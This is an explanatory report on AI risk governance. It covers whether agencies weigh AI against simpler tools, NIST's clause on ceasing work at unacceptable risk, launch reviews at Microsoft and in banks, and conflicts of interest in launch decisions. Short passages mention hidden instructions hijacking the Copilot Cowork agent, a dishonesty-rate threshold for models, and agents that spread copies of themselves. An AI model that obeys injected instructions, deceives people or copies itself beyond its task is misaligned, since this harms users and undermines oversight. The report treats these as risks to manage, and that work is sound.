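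However, the rule-based check would also beat the caseworkers, with 150 more frauds caught and 1,708 fewer wrongful flags. A bad human process is a reason to replace it, but the agency still has to show that AI is the best replacement. The agency also can't assume that the human process is worse than AI. For example, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool helps a Pennsylvania county decide which families to investigate for child maltreatment. Wang and colleagues cite a study by Cheng and colleagues that found the tool's recommendations were more racially disparate than those made before its introduction.

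A dispute over surgery shows how much the comparison depends on what people count. Kleinberg and colleagues, who favor wider use of prediction in policy, proposed predicting which Medicare patients would die within a year of a hip or knee replacement. They estimated that giving the operations of the riskiest 10% to lower-risk patients would avert 10,512 futile surgeries but postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have survived. Wang and colleagues object that nearly four people would lose an operation for each futile one averted. This overstates the loss, because other patients would receive those operations. It is harder to answer their other objection, that the model predicts death rather than who would benefit most from surgery, and that patients have no chance to say what risk they would accept.

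### Studies comparing simple and complex predictors

A simpler method is easiest to justify when it predicts equally well. Wang and colleagues describe two studies with that result. Dressel and Farid (2018) found that COMPAS, which had access to 137 features, was no more accurate or fair than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice. A simple linear model with two features nearly matched COMPAS. In the Fragile Families Challenge (2020), Salganik and colleagues examined predictions of children's well-being from thousands of data points collected over years. The machine-learning models predicted poorly and did about as well as simple linear models with a few variables.

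COMPAS and human judgment performed alike, so the result gives no reason to expect that replacing the tool with human judgment would improve accuracy. It gives a better reason to prefer the two-feature formula, which a judge can apply and a defendant can dispute.

Both studies predate the wide use of large language models, so they cannot show how a 2026 model would perform. Srinivasan and Laird still advised in 2025 that AI tends to be ineffective at predicting social outcomes such as recidivism, child abuse and job performance, but they offered this as a rule of thumb, not the result of a new test.

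These limits may persist, because people sometimes commit crimes on the spur of the moment, and a model cannot use information that nobody could have recorded. But a current model can use years of caseworkers' notes, which a two-variable formula cannot. An organization can find out whether the new model predicts better for its own task by running it and a simple formula on the same past cases, with the outcomes hidden.

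The studies also cover only predictions about people's lives. Srinivasan and Laird list drafting documents, reformatting content and writing code among the tasks AI tends to excel at, and a simple formula can't replace AI for those tasks.

### Tools for making the choice early

*The Situate AI Guidebook* (Kawakami, Coston and colleagues, 2024) contains 132 questions to help public agencies decide whether a proposed AI tool should go ahead at all. The team developed it over eight months with 32 agency leaders, AI developers, frontline workers and community advocates from four US agencies and three advocacy groups. Of the questions, 52 concern goals and intended use, 38 society and law, 18 data and modeling, and 24 organizational governance. For one question, staff imagine that the tool does its job perfectly and consider what problems this might create elsewhere.

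In the proposed process, a facilitator chooses a topic and invites the relevant people, who select and discuss a manageable number of questions. The facilitator then writes a report with a recommendation, the reasons for it, the main counterarguments and any follow-up tasks. The agency publishes the report and invites public comment. Participants do not have to agree, because the people consulted thought consensus was impractical. By requiring a record of reasons and counterarguments, the process fills a gap in NIST's documentation questions for MANAGE 1.1.

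Kawakami and colleagues have not shown that the guidebook leads to better decisions. They left that question to future research, and the agencies planned to pilot the guidebook.

Srinivasan and Laird give agencies a more direct procedure. An agency identifies a pressing problem and sets measurable goals, lists possible solutions, assesses whether AI is viable and compares it with the others, and publishes its reasoning. The assessment covers the evidence that the system works, the quality of the data, the agency's readiness and the results of risk assessments. Srinivasan and Laird say that some red flags should halt work at least until the agency has done more research, such as an inability to name serious benefits over the alternatives or a vendor's refusal to answer questions, even if the vendor cites trade secrets. They also tell agencies to repeat the assessment during development and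 after launch, and not to keep a system just because they have spent money on it.

### Whether agencies consider alternatives

Some US states require agencies to compare AI with alternatives. According to Srinivasan and Laird, Virginia's AI standard lets an agency use AI only if it has found AI to be the best of several solutions it considered, and requires it to analyze the costs and benefits of the alternatives. California's guidance on buying generative AI calls for research into the problem and a range of possible solutions. By March 2025, 13 states and the District of Columbia had executive orders on AI, most of which emphasized finding promising uses for it.

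Practice appears to lag behind such rules. People who worked with Kawakami and colleagues said agencies often overlook the questions in the guidebook. One described an "unexamined belief that an algorithm is always an improvement". A developer recalled leaders asking for a model to find fraud where nobody yet suspected any, presenting it as a "cool thing we could do". The developer realized the model would produce more referrals than staff could investigate.

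This is thin evidence about agencies in general, because only four of the 19 agencies the researchers approached took part, and the interviews ended in June 2023. Better evidence would require records of the projects agencies turned down. Srinivasan and Laird want agencies to publish their reasoning whenever they proceed with AI, but would make it optional to document a decision not to proceed.

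## When risk is unacceptable and work should cease

An organization may conclude that AI is the best available method for a task and still find its own system too dangerous to continue with. When a system presents "unacceptable negative risk levels", NIST advises that work on it "should cease in a safe manner until risks can be sufficiently managed". Small choices of wording in this one-sentence clause affect who has to stop, when, and for how long.

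### The wording of the clause

NIST gives three examples of unacceptable risk. The first is that "significant negative impacts are imminent", such as when a hospital learns just before launch that its dosing software doubles the dose for small children. The second is that "severe harms are actually occurring", such as when a benefits system is already cutting off the income of people who did nothing wrong. The third is that "catastrophic risks are present", which might describe a model that can guide an amateur through making a biological weapon.

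The clause applies when there is a risk of catastrophe, even if the catastrophe is not close. The example of severe harm, by contrast, covers only harm that is already happening. This limit matters little when severe harm is imminent, because that also counts as an imminent significant impact. But a severe harm that will probably occur within five years fits none of the examples, so the organization has to decide for itself whether the risk is unacceptable.

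Under NIST's definition of risk, a catastrophic outcome with a negligible probability is not a catastrophic risk. The example about catastrophic risks therefore does not cover a system merely because somebody can imagine a chain of events that leads from it to disaster, which is possible for almost any powerful system. NIST also opens the passage by warning that trying to eliminate negative risk entirely can be counterproductive. It does not say how probable a catastrophe has to be before work should stop.

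The word "should" makes the clause a recommendation, though a firmer one than NIST's advice for the Map stage, where an organization "may consider" a no-go decision.

The clause covers development as well as deployment, so a company that withdraws a dangerous chatbot from the public but keeps training it to be more capable follows only half of it. Read strictly, however, the clause would also stop engineers from repairing the fault, and the risk might never become manageable. The sensible reading is that an organization should stop work that creates or increases the risk but continue work that reduces it. NIST does not draw this distinction, so an organization should write down which work may continue before anyone has a reason to define it too broadly.

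NIST asks for a safe stop because an abrupt one can itself cause harm, for example if nurses have come to depend on the system for alarms. The stop lasts until the organization "can" sufficiently manage the risks, so it is permanent if no one finds a way to do so. A hasty organization could argue that a plan for a safeguard meets this condition, but it would be safer to wait until the safeguard has passed a test. NIST sets no time limit and does not name anyone to approve a restart.

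### How NIST arrived at the clause

NIST's December 2021 concept paper mentioned catastrophic risks but did not say to stop work. *Comments on the Initial Draft of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (Schuett and Anderljung, 2022) quotes the passage, which advised anyone dealing with such risks to consider the combined risk from unlikely but highly damaging effects. The passage also mentioned the need to ensure "the alignment of ever more powerful advanced AI systems", which roughly means making them act as people intend.

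NIST left the passage out of its first full draft in March 2022. On April 29, Schuett and Anderljung, who worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit in Oxford, asked NIST to put it back. They argued that even an unlikely catastrophe deserves significant attention because its impact could be so large, and noted that NIST already used the category of catastrophic effects in SP 800-30, its guide to risk assessments. They also called the draft's discussion of risk thresholds too vague and asked for a few examples.

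The second draft, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), followed on August 18 and contained the first version of the cease clause. GovAI had asked NIST to restore a passage about managing catastrophic risks, and the new clause went further because it was about stopping work. NIST said the draft incorporated feedback on the earlier one, so comments such as GovAI's may have had some influence.

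On September 28, five researchers at UC Berkeley quoted the new sentence and asked NIST to keep it. They believed there was broad agreement that prioritizing the highest risks is important, and they too cited SP 800-30 as a precedent. NIST kept the sentence in the final text of January 2023 but changed it in several places.

| | Draft of August 2022 | Final text of January 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Section | Risk Tolerance | Risk Prioritization |
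| Opening | "In some cases" | "In cases" |
| Level of risk | "the highest risk" | "unacceptable negative risk levels" |
| The three situations | Listed without "such as" | Introduced by "such as" |
| Imminent impacts | "negative impacts" | "significant negative impacts" |
| Work can resume when risks are | "sufficiently mitigated" | "sufficiently managed" |

Removing "some" made the clause stricter, since the draft had called for a stop in only some of the highest-risk cases. "Highest" was also a poor test because it ranks systems against each other. A company that makes only film recommenders still has one that ranks highest in risk, and a company whose systems are all dangerous may have several that should be stopped. Under "unacceptable", each system is compared with a limit instead, although the word doesn't specify who sets that limit.

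The draft's three situations looked like a complete list. Adding "such as" makes them examples, so an organization can also stop for other reasons, like a gradual loss of privacy that never becomes an emergency. The word "significant" excludes trivial harms. Without it, the clause would arguably cover a spam filter that is about to misfile a message.

The change from "mitigated" to "managed" made it easier to resume work. Mitigating a risk means reducing it, but under MANAGE 1.3 an organization can also respond to a risk by transferring or accepting it. For example, a bank could manage its own exposure by insuring itself against lawsuits over its loan software, without making applicants any safer. Accepting the risk makes even less sense here, because the organization has already judged it unacceptable and would first have to revise its limit.

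### The objection that the clause is circular

The main objection to the clause is that an organization can always avoid it by choosing a generous limit:

1. The clause applies only when a system's negative risk is unacceptable.
2. Risk is unacceptable when it exceeds the organization's risk tolerance.
3. NIST "does not prescribe risk tolerance", so where no law or sector norm sets one, the organization sets its own.
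4. An organization that wants to continue can therefore set its tolerance above whatever risk its system presents.
5. The clause therefore binds nobody who does not already want to stop.

The ACLU (2022), a civil liberties organization, gave a reason to expect this problem in practice. In its comments on the second draft, it told NIST to address the competing incentives of profit-seeking organizations and of unequal societies where tolerance of risk differs. A company collects the revenue from a launch, while other people may bear much of the harm.

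An organization's risk tolerance can readily follow its business goals. In his notes on NIST's second draft, reviewer Chris McClean asked for simple guidance on setting a tolerance, which would have been useful. He then suggested that organizations revisit the tolerance to align it with their "strategy and market position". This is ordinary practice when a company is risking its own money, but when strangers' lives are at risk, it means that competition helps determine which risks are unacceptable.

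The weakest premise, which NIST does not state, is that "unacceptable" means "above the organization's own tolerance". NIST refers to the level of risk "acceptable to organizations or society", so a risk could be unacceptable to the public even if the company would accept it. But NIST provides no way to find out what society accepts, so this objection does little to help a manager who has to decide soon.

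The examples provide a better reply because they limit how much risk an organization can tolerate. If a system is causing severe harm, NIST has already classed its risk as unacceptable, and an organization that sets a higher tolerance is no longer following the text. Organizations can still disagree about what "severe" or "catastrophic" means. SP 800-30 could reduce that disagreement. As Schuett and Anderljung quote it, the guide lists loss of life and serious life-threatening injuries among severe or catastrophic effects. Its scale also includes major financial loss, however, so an organization would have to separate harm to people from its own financial losses.

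Another reply is that if an organization writes down its risk tolerance, an auditor can check whether it has exceeded the limit or quietly raised it. Schuett and Anderljung recommended an internal audit function because they feared that some organizations would treat the framework as a box-ticking exercise, especially for unlikely but very damaging risks.

Outsiders can also examine a published limit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) discusses a developer that would deploy a system only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry and had a dishonesty rate below 50% on a test called MASK. The study accepts that such criteria could amount to a policy for holding back deployment, but it faults the developer for having no threshold for stopping development and no process for withdrawing a system. Readers can also question whether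 a dishonesty rate of 49% should be acceptable, while an auditor who checks only for compliance would pass it.

Laws and contracts can set a risk limit from outside the organization. A hospital could buy diagnostic software under a contract that repeats the cease clause, specifies a maximum error rate, and gives the hospital the power to order a stop. A binding government rule can do the same for a whole sector. If a legislature copied the clause without adding a number, "unacceptable" would remain vague, but a regulator or court would decide what it means, rather than the company that wants to launch.

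The Berkeley researchers who have done most to promote the clause wanted mandatory standards as well as voluntary guidance. Their Tech Policy Press article, *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems*, called for standards that include criteria for unacceptable risk and that regulators could enforce on developers of general-purpose AI.

The objection is right about an organization determined to continue, though such an organization could ignore a voluntary framework anyway. It is less convincing for an organization that intends to follow the text, because that organization has to stop in the cases NIST describes. If it recorded its risk tolerance in advance, it also has to stop when the risk exceeds that tolerance, so the clause is far more useful with a written limit.

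### Later guidance on halting

In July 2024, NIST published *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (AI 600-1), a profile that adapts the framework to generative AI, which produces text, images, audio and other content. The profile lists suggested actions under the framework's numbered outcomes. One suggested action under GOVERN 1.3 is to "devise a plan to halt development or deployment" of a generative system that poses unacceptable negative risk.

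This makes the advice to halt harder to overlook, because the action is listed under a numbered outcome, while the cease clause is in the framework's explanatory text. An auditor can ask to see the plan, but a company can have a plan to halt and never carry it out. The action also refers to "development or deployment", where the cease clause uses "and", so a company could satisfy it with a plan to withdraw its chatbot and no plan to interrupt training.

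In the action just before the cease clause, NIST suggests that organizations reevaluate their risk tolerances to account for unacceptable risk. The examples match those in the cease clause, except that "large-scale risks could occur" replaces "catastrophic risks are present". This wording covers more cases, because a large-scale risk need not be catastrophic and "could occur" includes dangers that have not yet arisen. The request is weaker, however, because an organization can reconsider its tolerance without stopping work.

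Other actions that NIST suggests could be part of a plan for halting work. NIST recommends setting minimum thresholds for performance or assurance as part of go/no-go approval. It also suggests that, before developing a highly capable model, an organization have a test plan and a response policy for dangerous capabilities related to cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also suggests protecting whistleblowers who report a specific and well-substantiated risk to public safety. Whistleblowers may be the only people who know that a company has passed its own limit.

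The U.S. AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST, wrote more detailed guidance for developers of foundation models, the large models that others adapt to many tasks. Known as AI 800-1, it deals only with deliberate misuse. The first draft, U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), came close to a working rule for stopping:

- The developer identifies a level of misuse risk that it considers unacceptable, with a threshold for each threat profile. A threat profile describes who might misuse the model, for what task, and with which capabilities.
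- Before developing a more dangerous model, the developer compares the predicted risk with its tolerance. It adjusts or halts development until it has adequately managed the risk that somebody will steal the model.
- The developer proceeds only with deployments whose misuse risk it has adequately managed. Otherwise it decides whether to modify, delay or cancel them.

The circularity objection also applies to the draft. The draft told developers to weigh benefits when setting thresholds and to refine the thresholds if, for example, the expected benefits increased. A company that came to expect higher sales could cite that expectation as a reason to tolerate more risk, although the draft did not say that commercial gain counts as a benefit.

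More than 70 experts commented on the first draft, according to NIST. The second draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), is longer but less definite about stopping. It drops the practice of identifying an unacceptable level of risk. Instead, it advises developers to match safeguards to the capabilities they expect and to consider the risk in the context of their tolerances. If they cannot adequately manage the risk of a deployment, they are to determine whether to modify or delay it, and that passage no longer mentions canceling it. The second draft still advises adjusting or halting development, but now in response to an increased risk that outsiders or insiders will gain unauthorized access. In both drafts, the explicit advice on halting development is tied to the model's security, not to everything that might make it dangerous.

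In its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), the Center for AI Policy welcomed several revisions and proposed five more, starting with risk thresholds. Thresholds matter because a developer that has not decided how much risk is too much cannot tell when to delay.

The second draft improves on the cease clause by recommending a margin of safety between the risk a developer estimates and the risk the model may present. The institute suggests a larger margin for risks that are more severe or less certain.

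The draft also notes that once a developer has made a model's weights widely available, its options for rolling back the release or preventing further sharing are "severely limited". Weights are the numbers that define a trained model, and anyone who has a copy can run the model or share it, even after the developer stops distributing it. The developer therefore has to decide whether the risk is unacceptable before releasing the weights.

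*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) ties the clause to particular decisions. Four of its authors were among the five Berkeley researchers who had asked NIST to keep the clause. The profile's high-priority steps, which it treats as minimum expectations for users, include setting thresholds that prevent unacceptable risks. It lists this step under MAP 1.5, the framework's outcome on risk tolerance, and quotes the cease clause there as an example. A developer who works through the framework outcome by outcome would therefore come across the clause.

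Barrett and colleagues also want developers to check or update all the high-priority steps when they make go/no-go decisions, especially before major stages or investments. A developer would therefore assess whether the risk had become unacceptable before paying for the next large training run, when stopping is cheaper. Barrett and colleagues recommend documenting the safeguards considered and the reasons for each choice, which would help an auditor detect whether the developer had changed its risk limit.

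Version 1.1, from January 2025, is the profile's first annual update, according to CITRIS's *Policy Lab helps craft new standards on AI risks, ethics*. Berkeley researchers have also written a profile for AI agents, which can plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. The agent profile builds on the NIST framework too, and covers dangers such as agents that spread copies of themselves, according to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight*.

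### A severe harm of unknown probability

A chemistry model might help an amateur produce a nerve agent. Its developer estimates that an attack could kill 10,000 people, but can only place the chance that the model leads to one between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 1,000. The simplest way to combine these figures is to multiply them, which gives between 0.001 and 10 expected deaths. If the developer's limit is 0.1, the risk could be anywhere from 100 times below the limit to 100 times above it.

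The cease clause does not resolve this, because whether a catastrophic risk is "present" depends on the unknown probability. The later guidance is more helpful. Its larger margin of safety for severe and uncertain risks favors acting on the upper estimate, and so waiting until evidence brings the probability below 1 in 100,000. The U.S. AI Safety Institute also suggests that developers consider taking more time to estimate risk more reliably, or deploying the model in a more limited way. The chemistry developer could let a few vetted laboratories use the model while it investigates.

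NIST's generative AI profile covers only risks for which there was already empirical evidence, and leaves out "speculative risks" from more advanced future systems. This omission doesn't show that those risks are small, so it isn't a reason to go ahead. Barrett and colleagues advise developers to track important risks even when they cannot yet measure them.

Caution can delay benefits, since the same model may help chemists find medicines. A developer that treated every unmeasured risk as unacceptable would never release anything. The case for waiting is strongest when the possible harm is very large and irreversible, and there is a realistic way to learn more during the delay.

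### A harm that falls on outsiders

An image generator can satisfy all its customers and still harm other people, as when some customers use it to make fake sexual images of their classmates. The clause on ceasing development and deployment applies in this case because it covers severe harms to anyone. NIST notes that a system may harm people who don't use it directly, and its definition of harm includes harm to communities, society and the environment.

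The company sets the risk tolerance, but the classmates bear most of the risk. They have no account to cancel, and the company may not hear from them. The second draft of the framework gave affected people a "consultative role", which the ACLU considered inadequate. It wanted affected communities to be key decision-makers who could contest whether an AI system should be used at all. NIST later suggested in AI 600-1 that organizations obtain input from communities to identify unacceptable uses, but this is still consultation.

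Giving every affected person a veto would go too far, since even a good fraud detector affects people who would object to it. A company can instead give a harm to an outsider the same weight as an equal harm to a customer, and provide a way for people without accounts to report harm. If the company can reliably prevent the generator from making sexual images of real people, it may need to stop only that function. Otherwise, the clause supports withdrawing the generator until the company can do so.

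### A risk that appears only if development continues

Sometimes the next stage of work creates the danger. A half-trained model may be unable to break into computer networks, but its developer may expect it to gain that ability with further training. On a narrow reading of the clause, the developer may continue because the current model poses no catastrophic risk. But by the time tests detect the new ability, the dangerous model already exists, and an intruder could steal it even if the developer never releases it.

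A broader reading, which counts the expected danger as part of the risk of continuing, fits the framework better. NIST acknowledges that a risk may be latent at one stage and increase later. The clause also lists development separately, which would be of little use if the developer had to wait for harm to reach the public.

The guidance for developers supports the broader reading. Both drafts of AI 800-1 recommend estimating a model's capabilities in advance by comparing it with existing models. They also advise against developing a model whose safety depends on confidentiality until the developer has sufficiently reduced the risk of theft. For the half-trained model, this means securing the computers before the next stage of training begins. Barrett and colleagues add that developers can scale up in increments, so that they learn something from each step before taking the next.

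Forecasts of a model's capabilities can be too high or too low. The U.S. AI Safety Institute acknowledges that the amount of data and computing used to train a model is an imprecise guide to what it will be able to do. Underestimating a model is more dangerous than overestimating it, which only delays the developer. Tests during training can reveal an underestimate in time if the developer has decided beforehand which result would make it halt.

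## Who makes the launch decision and how it is reviewed

A risk limit set before testing helps only if someone compares the results with it and has the power to stop a launch. The people who know a system best often most want to release it, so an organization has to decide how much say to give them in the launch decision.

### What NIST expects of executives and reviewers

Under GOVERN 2.3, an organization's executive leadership "takes responsibility for decisions about risks" in developing and deploying AI systems. Under MEASURE 1.3, regular assessments involve internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system, independent assessors, or both. NIST says independent review can make testing more effective and reduce internal bias and conflicts of interest.

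Neither provision specifies who makes the launch decision. An executive can take responsibility for a launch that a product team approved on its own. Under MEASURE 1.3, an engineer from another team qualifies as an assessor, even if both teams report to the same manager. NIST does not give assessors a vote on the launch.

The first draft of GOVERN 2.3 had executives consider decisions about development and deployment "ultimately to be their responsibility". In 2022 BSA, a trade group for software companies, asked NIST to make the provision more specific by giving executives a role in go/no-go decisions for high-risk systems. It also wanted the category GOVERN 2 to mention clear escalation paths and separate layers of independent review. The final GOVERN 2 contains none of these additions.

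The same draft had a provision under Map for judging whether a system's benefits outweigh its risks, ideally by an independent third party or experts other than the front-line developers. In the final text, MEASURE 1.3 involves such people in assessing the system, but MANAGE 1.1, which covers the decision to proceed, mentions no independent reviewer.

### How a launch gate works

A launch gate is a point that a system cannot pass without recorded approval. NIST does not prescribe a procedure for one, but the benefits agency with the fraud model could build its gate as follows.

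The agency first sets entry criteria. The project team cannot request a review until it has finished its tests and written down the model's purpose, the risk tolerance and a plan for switching the model off. Otherwise reviewers would spend their time on half-finished work, and the team might treat early comments as approval.

The team then submits its evidence, which should include every test result, the comparison with the rule-based check, known faults and the monitoring plan. Reviewers who did not build the model examine the evidence and repeat at least some of the tests. The agency might choose a statistician, a lawyer, an experienced caseworker and someone who can speak for claimants. The reviewers recommend one of five outcomes.

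| Outcome | When it would suit the fraud model |
|---|---|
| Approve | The model and the rule-based check together catch 770 frauds and wrongly flag 1,700 people, which meets the goal and the tolerance |
| Approve with conditions | The model meets both only if caseworkers review every flag, so the agency makes that review mandatory |
| Limit the release | The model meets both on past claims, but caseworkers have never used it, so it starts in one office |
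| Return for more work | The model misses its goal at the stricter threshold, and the team has not yet tested it together with the rules |
| Reject | The training data show whom investigators suspected, not who committed fraud, and the agency cannot get better data |

When the agency approves a launch with conditions, it should give each condition an owner and a date. Someone has to check that the team meets the conditions, or the approval soon becomes unconditional in practice.

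After the review, a named executive signs the decision, which puts GOVERN 2.3 into practice. The signature should cover one version of the model and one use, so that nobody can later apply it to a different system. An executive who overrules the reviewers should record the reasons.

The approval should also list what would trigger a new review, such as a new version, a new group of claimants, a serious incident or a rate of wrongful flags above the limit. BSA asked NIST to cover revalidation both on a schedule and outside the regular cycle.

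### Microsoft's review of sensitive uses

Microsoft aligns its risk management with the four NIST functions and adds a central review before release. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), employees answer a few factual questions about a new generative AI product or feature, and an automated process directs them to the requirements that fit the risk of that product or feature. Teams submitted nearly 2,500 such cases between July 2025 and June 2026.

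Some projects also go to the company's Office of Responsible AI for a "Sensitive Uses" review. A project needs this review if its foreseeable use or misuse could have a consequential effect on a person's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. The program has processed more than 1,900 submissions since 2019, including about 450 in the year to June 2026. Of the submissions that year, more than 30% involved agents or similar autonomous features, and nearly 30% were custom systems for particular customers.

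Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send email and manage calendars in Microsoft 365, needed this review because it acts on a user's behalf. The Sensitive Uses team and Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks systems to find weaknesses, identified the main risks, including that hidden instructions in outside content could hijack the agent. The product team then ran its own evaluations and added safeguards. For example, the agent needs the user's approval to send or change anything, unless the original instructions already gave permission. Microsoft offered Cowork through a limited program in late March 2026 and made it generally available in June.

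Copilot Health, which answers questions using a person's health records and data from wearable devices, also went through the process. The reviewers and the product team worried that users would leave out important details, a problem Bean and colleagues observed in their trial. The team designed the product to ask follow-up questions, and members of the public and more than 250 clinicians evaluated it. Microsoft released it to selected adults in the United States in May 2026.

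Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) explains that the company's AI Red Team, which is independent of the product teams, manually attacks products and models classed as high-risk. For the rest, developers generally do this testing themselves, and a launch-readiness assessment covers their work. The initial classification is therefore important, because a team that underrates its product's risk may avoid independent testing. Microsoft has since added quality control to the process that assigns risk levels.

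Microsoft's description of the program includes the number of submissions but not the number of refusals. The company says it has declined to build and deploy specific AI applications, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech*. A refusal rate would be hard to interpret, since a low one could mean that reviewers approve almost anything or that teams drop their worst ideas before submitting them. Figures on how often reviewers delayed a launch and how often an executive overruled them would be more informative.

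### Model validation in banks

Banks have a longer tradition of reviewing models before use. In 2011 the Federal Reserve issued a letter, SR 11-7, built around "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who could identify a model's limitations and bring about appropriate changes. According to the letter, effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. Validators have the wrong incentives if their bonuses rise with each launch, and they have no influence if nobody has to respond to their reports.

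The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 on April 17, 2026. The new letter, SR 26-2, carries the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) and is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It keeps effective challenge and describes the people who provide it as having expertise, sufficient independence, and enough standing in the organization to bring about change.

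For loan-scoring software, validators would examine the design, data and assumptions, then compare the model's predictions with what borrowers actually did. Monitoring continues after launch, and the bank should consider further analysis when extending a model to a new use.

Validation generally comes before first use, but the agencies allow exceptions, such as for an urgent business need. The bank should then tell the relevant people about the model's limitations and choose suitable controls, such as restricting its use. An exception makes sense if a financial crisis has made the old model useless. But the agencies set no deadline for completing a late validation, and a business unit that wants to launch can usually find some reason for urgency.

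The agencies state that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that a bank will not face supervisory criticism for failing to follow it, although they may still act against violations of law or unsafe practices. They define model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", and their examples are mostly problems for the bank. A validator who adopts this definition may give little weight to a creditworthy applicant whom the software wrongly rejects, although NIST's definition of harm clearly includes that applicant.

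SR 26-2 also excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the agencies call novel and rapidly evolving. The OCC partly filled this gap on November 4, 2026, with a framework for its bank examiners. The framework suggests that uses with more serious potential consequences may warrant more independent validation, even when the technology is simple. For example, a basic rule-based agent that can start payments may pose more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents.

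Under the framework, as summarized in Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may identify accountable executives, establish who has authority to approve a system at meaningful points in its life, and reassess each use before deployment and after material changes. The law firm notes that none of this creates enforceable requirements. Examiners can ask a bank who approved its chatbot, but if no one did, the framework gives them no new rule to enforce.

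### A go/no-go meeting for small medical developers

A small company cannot afford a validation department. *A Practical SAFE-AI Framework for Small and Medium-Sized Enterprises* (2025) proposes a simpler way for companies that develop medical AI to decide on deployment. After assessing the system, everyone involved attends a formal, documented meeting and tries to reach a consensus on whether the work is "good enough" to deploy. The meeting includes leaders with the authority to weigh the algorithm's risks against the needs of the business. If the answer is no, the participants update the metrics and assess the system again.

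This has the advantage of giving the decision-maker direct access to the evidence. But in a company with ten employees, everyone in the meeting may depend on the product for their salary, and seeking consensus puts pressure on a lone dissenter. The updated metrics are another weakness, since a team could replace a standard it failed with one it expects to pass. A hospital that buys the product has good reason to hold its own go/no-go meeting, with clinicians who gain nothing from the sale.

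### What people involved in launches report

Product managers coordinate the engineers, designers and others who work on a product, and colleagues often assume they also control its release. For *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 US product managers, most of them in the technology industry, and surveyed 303 people in product management, just over half of them in the US.

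The product managers described their role as closer to a guardrail than a gatekeeper, upholding standards that senior leaders had set. But earlier studies that Smith and colleagues review found that software engineers and ethics specialists looked to product managers for these decisions. If engineers expect the product manager to object and the product manager expects executives to, a faulty product can reach its launch date without anyone having decided to launch it.

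Product managers could take some steps alone, such as reviewing their team's work or protecting personal data, but they needed the organization's backing to commission an audit or delay a launch. The study cites earlier evidence that organizations adopt internal audits less often because audits are hard to carry out. Some responsible practices were up to fourteen times more likely with committed leaders and organizational principles. That figure comes from a survey, so it can't prove that the leaders or principles caused the difference. Companies that already review their products carefully may be more likely to publish principles. The survey result is consistent with what the interviewees said about their limited power.

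Deadlines and revenue work against review less visibly than an order to launch does. Smith and colleagues cite research in which organizations that prized profit and speed to market treated ethics as peripheral. A product manager whose performance targets include a release date but no measure of safety is marked down for delay and gets no credit for preventing harm.

Resistance can also begin among the developers. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) describes an effort to improve one technology organization's responsible AI (RAI) process with templates, checklists and audits. After sitting in on governance and project meetings and interviewing team members, the researchers concluded that the more pressing problem was practitioners' disconnect from these tools and resistance to using them. The study covered a single organization, but the finding points to a weakness in any review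 that relies on teams to report their own projects, because a team that thinks the rules don't apply to its model may never submit it.

In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies involving people who work on AI in industry, published between 2019 and August 2025. They found that responsible AI work had become more professional and routine, but many practitioners still lacked the training and organizational support to do it well.

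The evidence consists largely of what people told researchers. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 participants, and only two included controlled experiments. About 80% had participants from the United States, and only nine had any from Asia. Interviews can reveal why a reviewer keeps quiet about a problem, but they are a poor way to find out how often reviews end in rejection or whether products that pass a review cause less harm than products that were not reviewed.

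### The conflict of interest when the builder decides

There is a reasonable case for letting builders decide whether to launch. They know the system's faults better than anyone, and an outsider with two weeks to review it depends heavily on what the builders disclose. Outsiders can also misread a result or hold up a useful product over a minor flaw.

Builders have a stake in the launch decision and also control the evidence for it. They choose which tests to run and when to stop, and they can mislead themselves without intending to cheat. Suppose a model exceeds its risk limit but has a 10% chance of passing any single test by luck. If the team runs five independent tests and submits only the best result, the chance of showing a pass is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. A reviewer who sees only that result cannot tell that it was chosen from five.

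The developers should have to submit all of their results, and the reviewers should keep a set of test cases that the developers have never seen. These rules would help even if the reviewers know less about the technology than the developers do. The developers can still explain the system and answer questions at the launch review, but they don't get a vote.

GOVERN 2.3 makes executives accountable for the launch decision, but that does not remove the conflict of interest. An executive who has promised investors a new product may want the launch even more than the engineers do.

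### Whether reviewers need authority

Critics of internal review object that reviewers without authority only document decisions already made. By the final review, the company may have announced a launch date and signed up customers, so reviewers can realistically ask for only small changes. The Federal Reserve's guidance supports this objection, since it treats having the standing to get changes made as part of effective challenge.

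A review can improve a product without stopping it. When Microsoft tested its image generator MAI-Image-1, the team found that the model could include children in images when the user had not explicitly asked for them. The team adjusted the sensitivity of the safety system, accepting that this would also block some harmless images. This is Microsoft's own account, and it doesn't show whether the company would have cancelled the product if no other remedy had been adequate.

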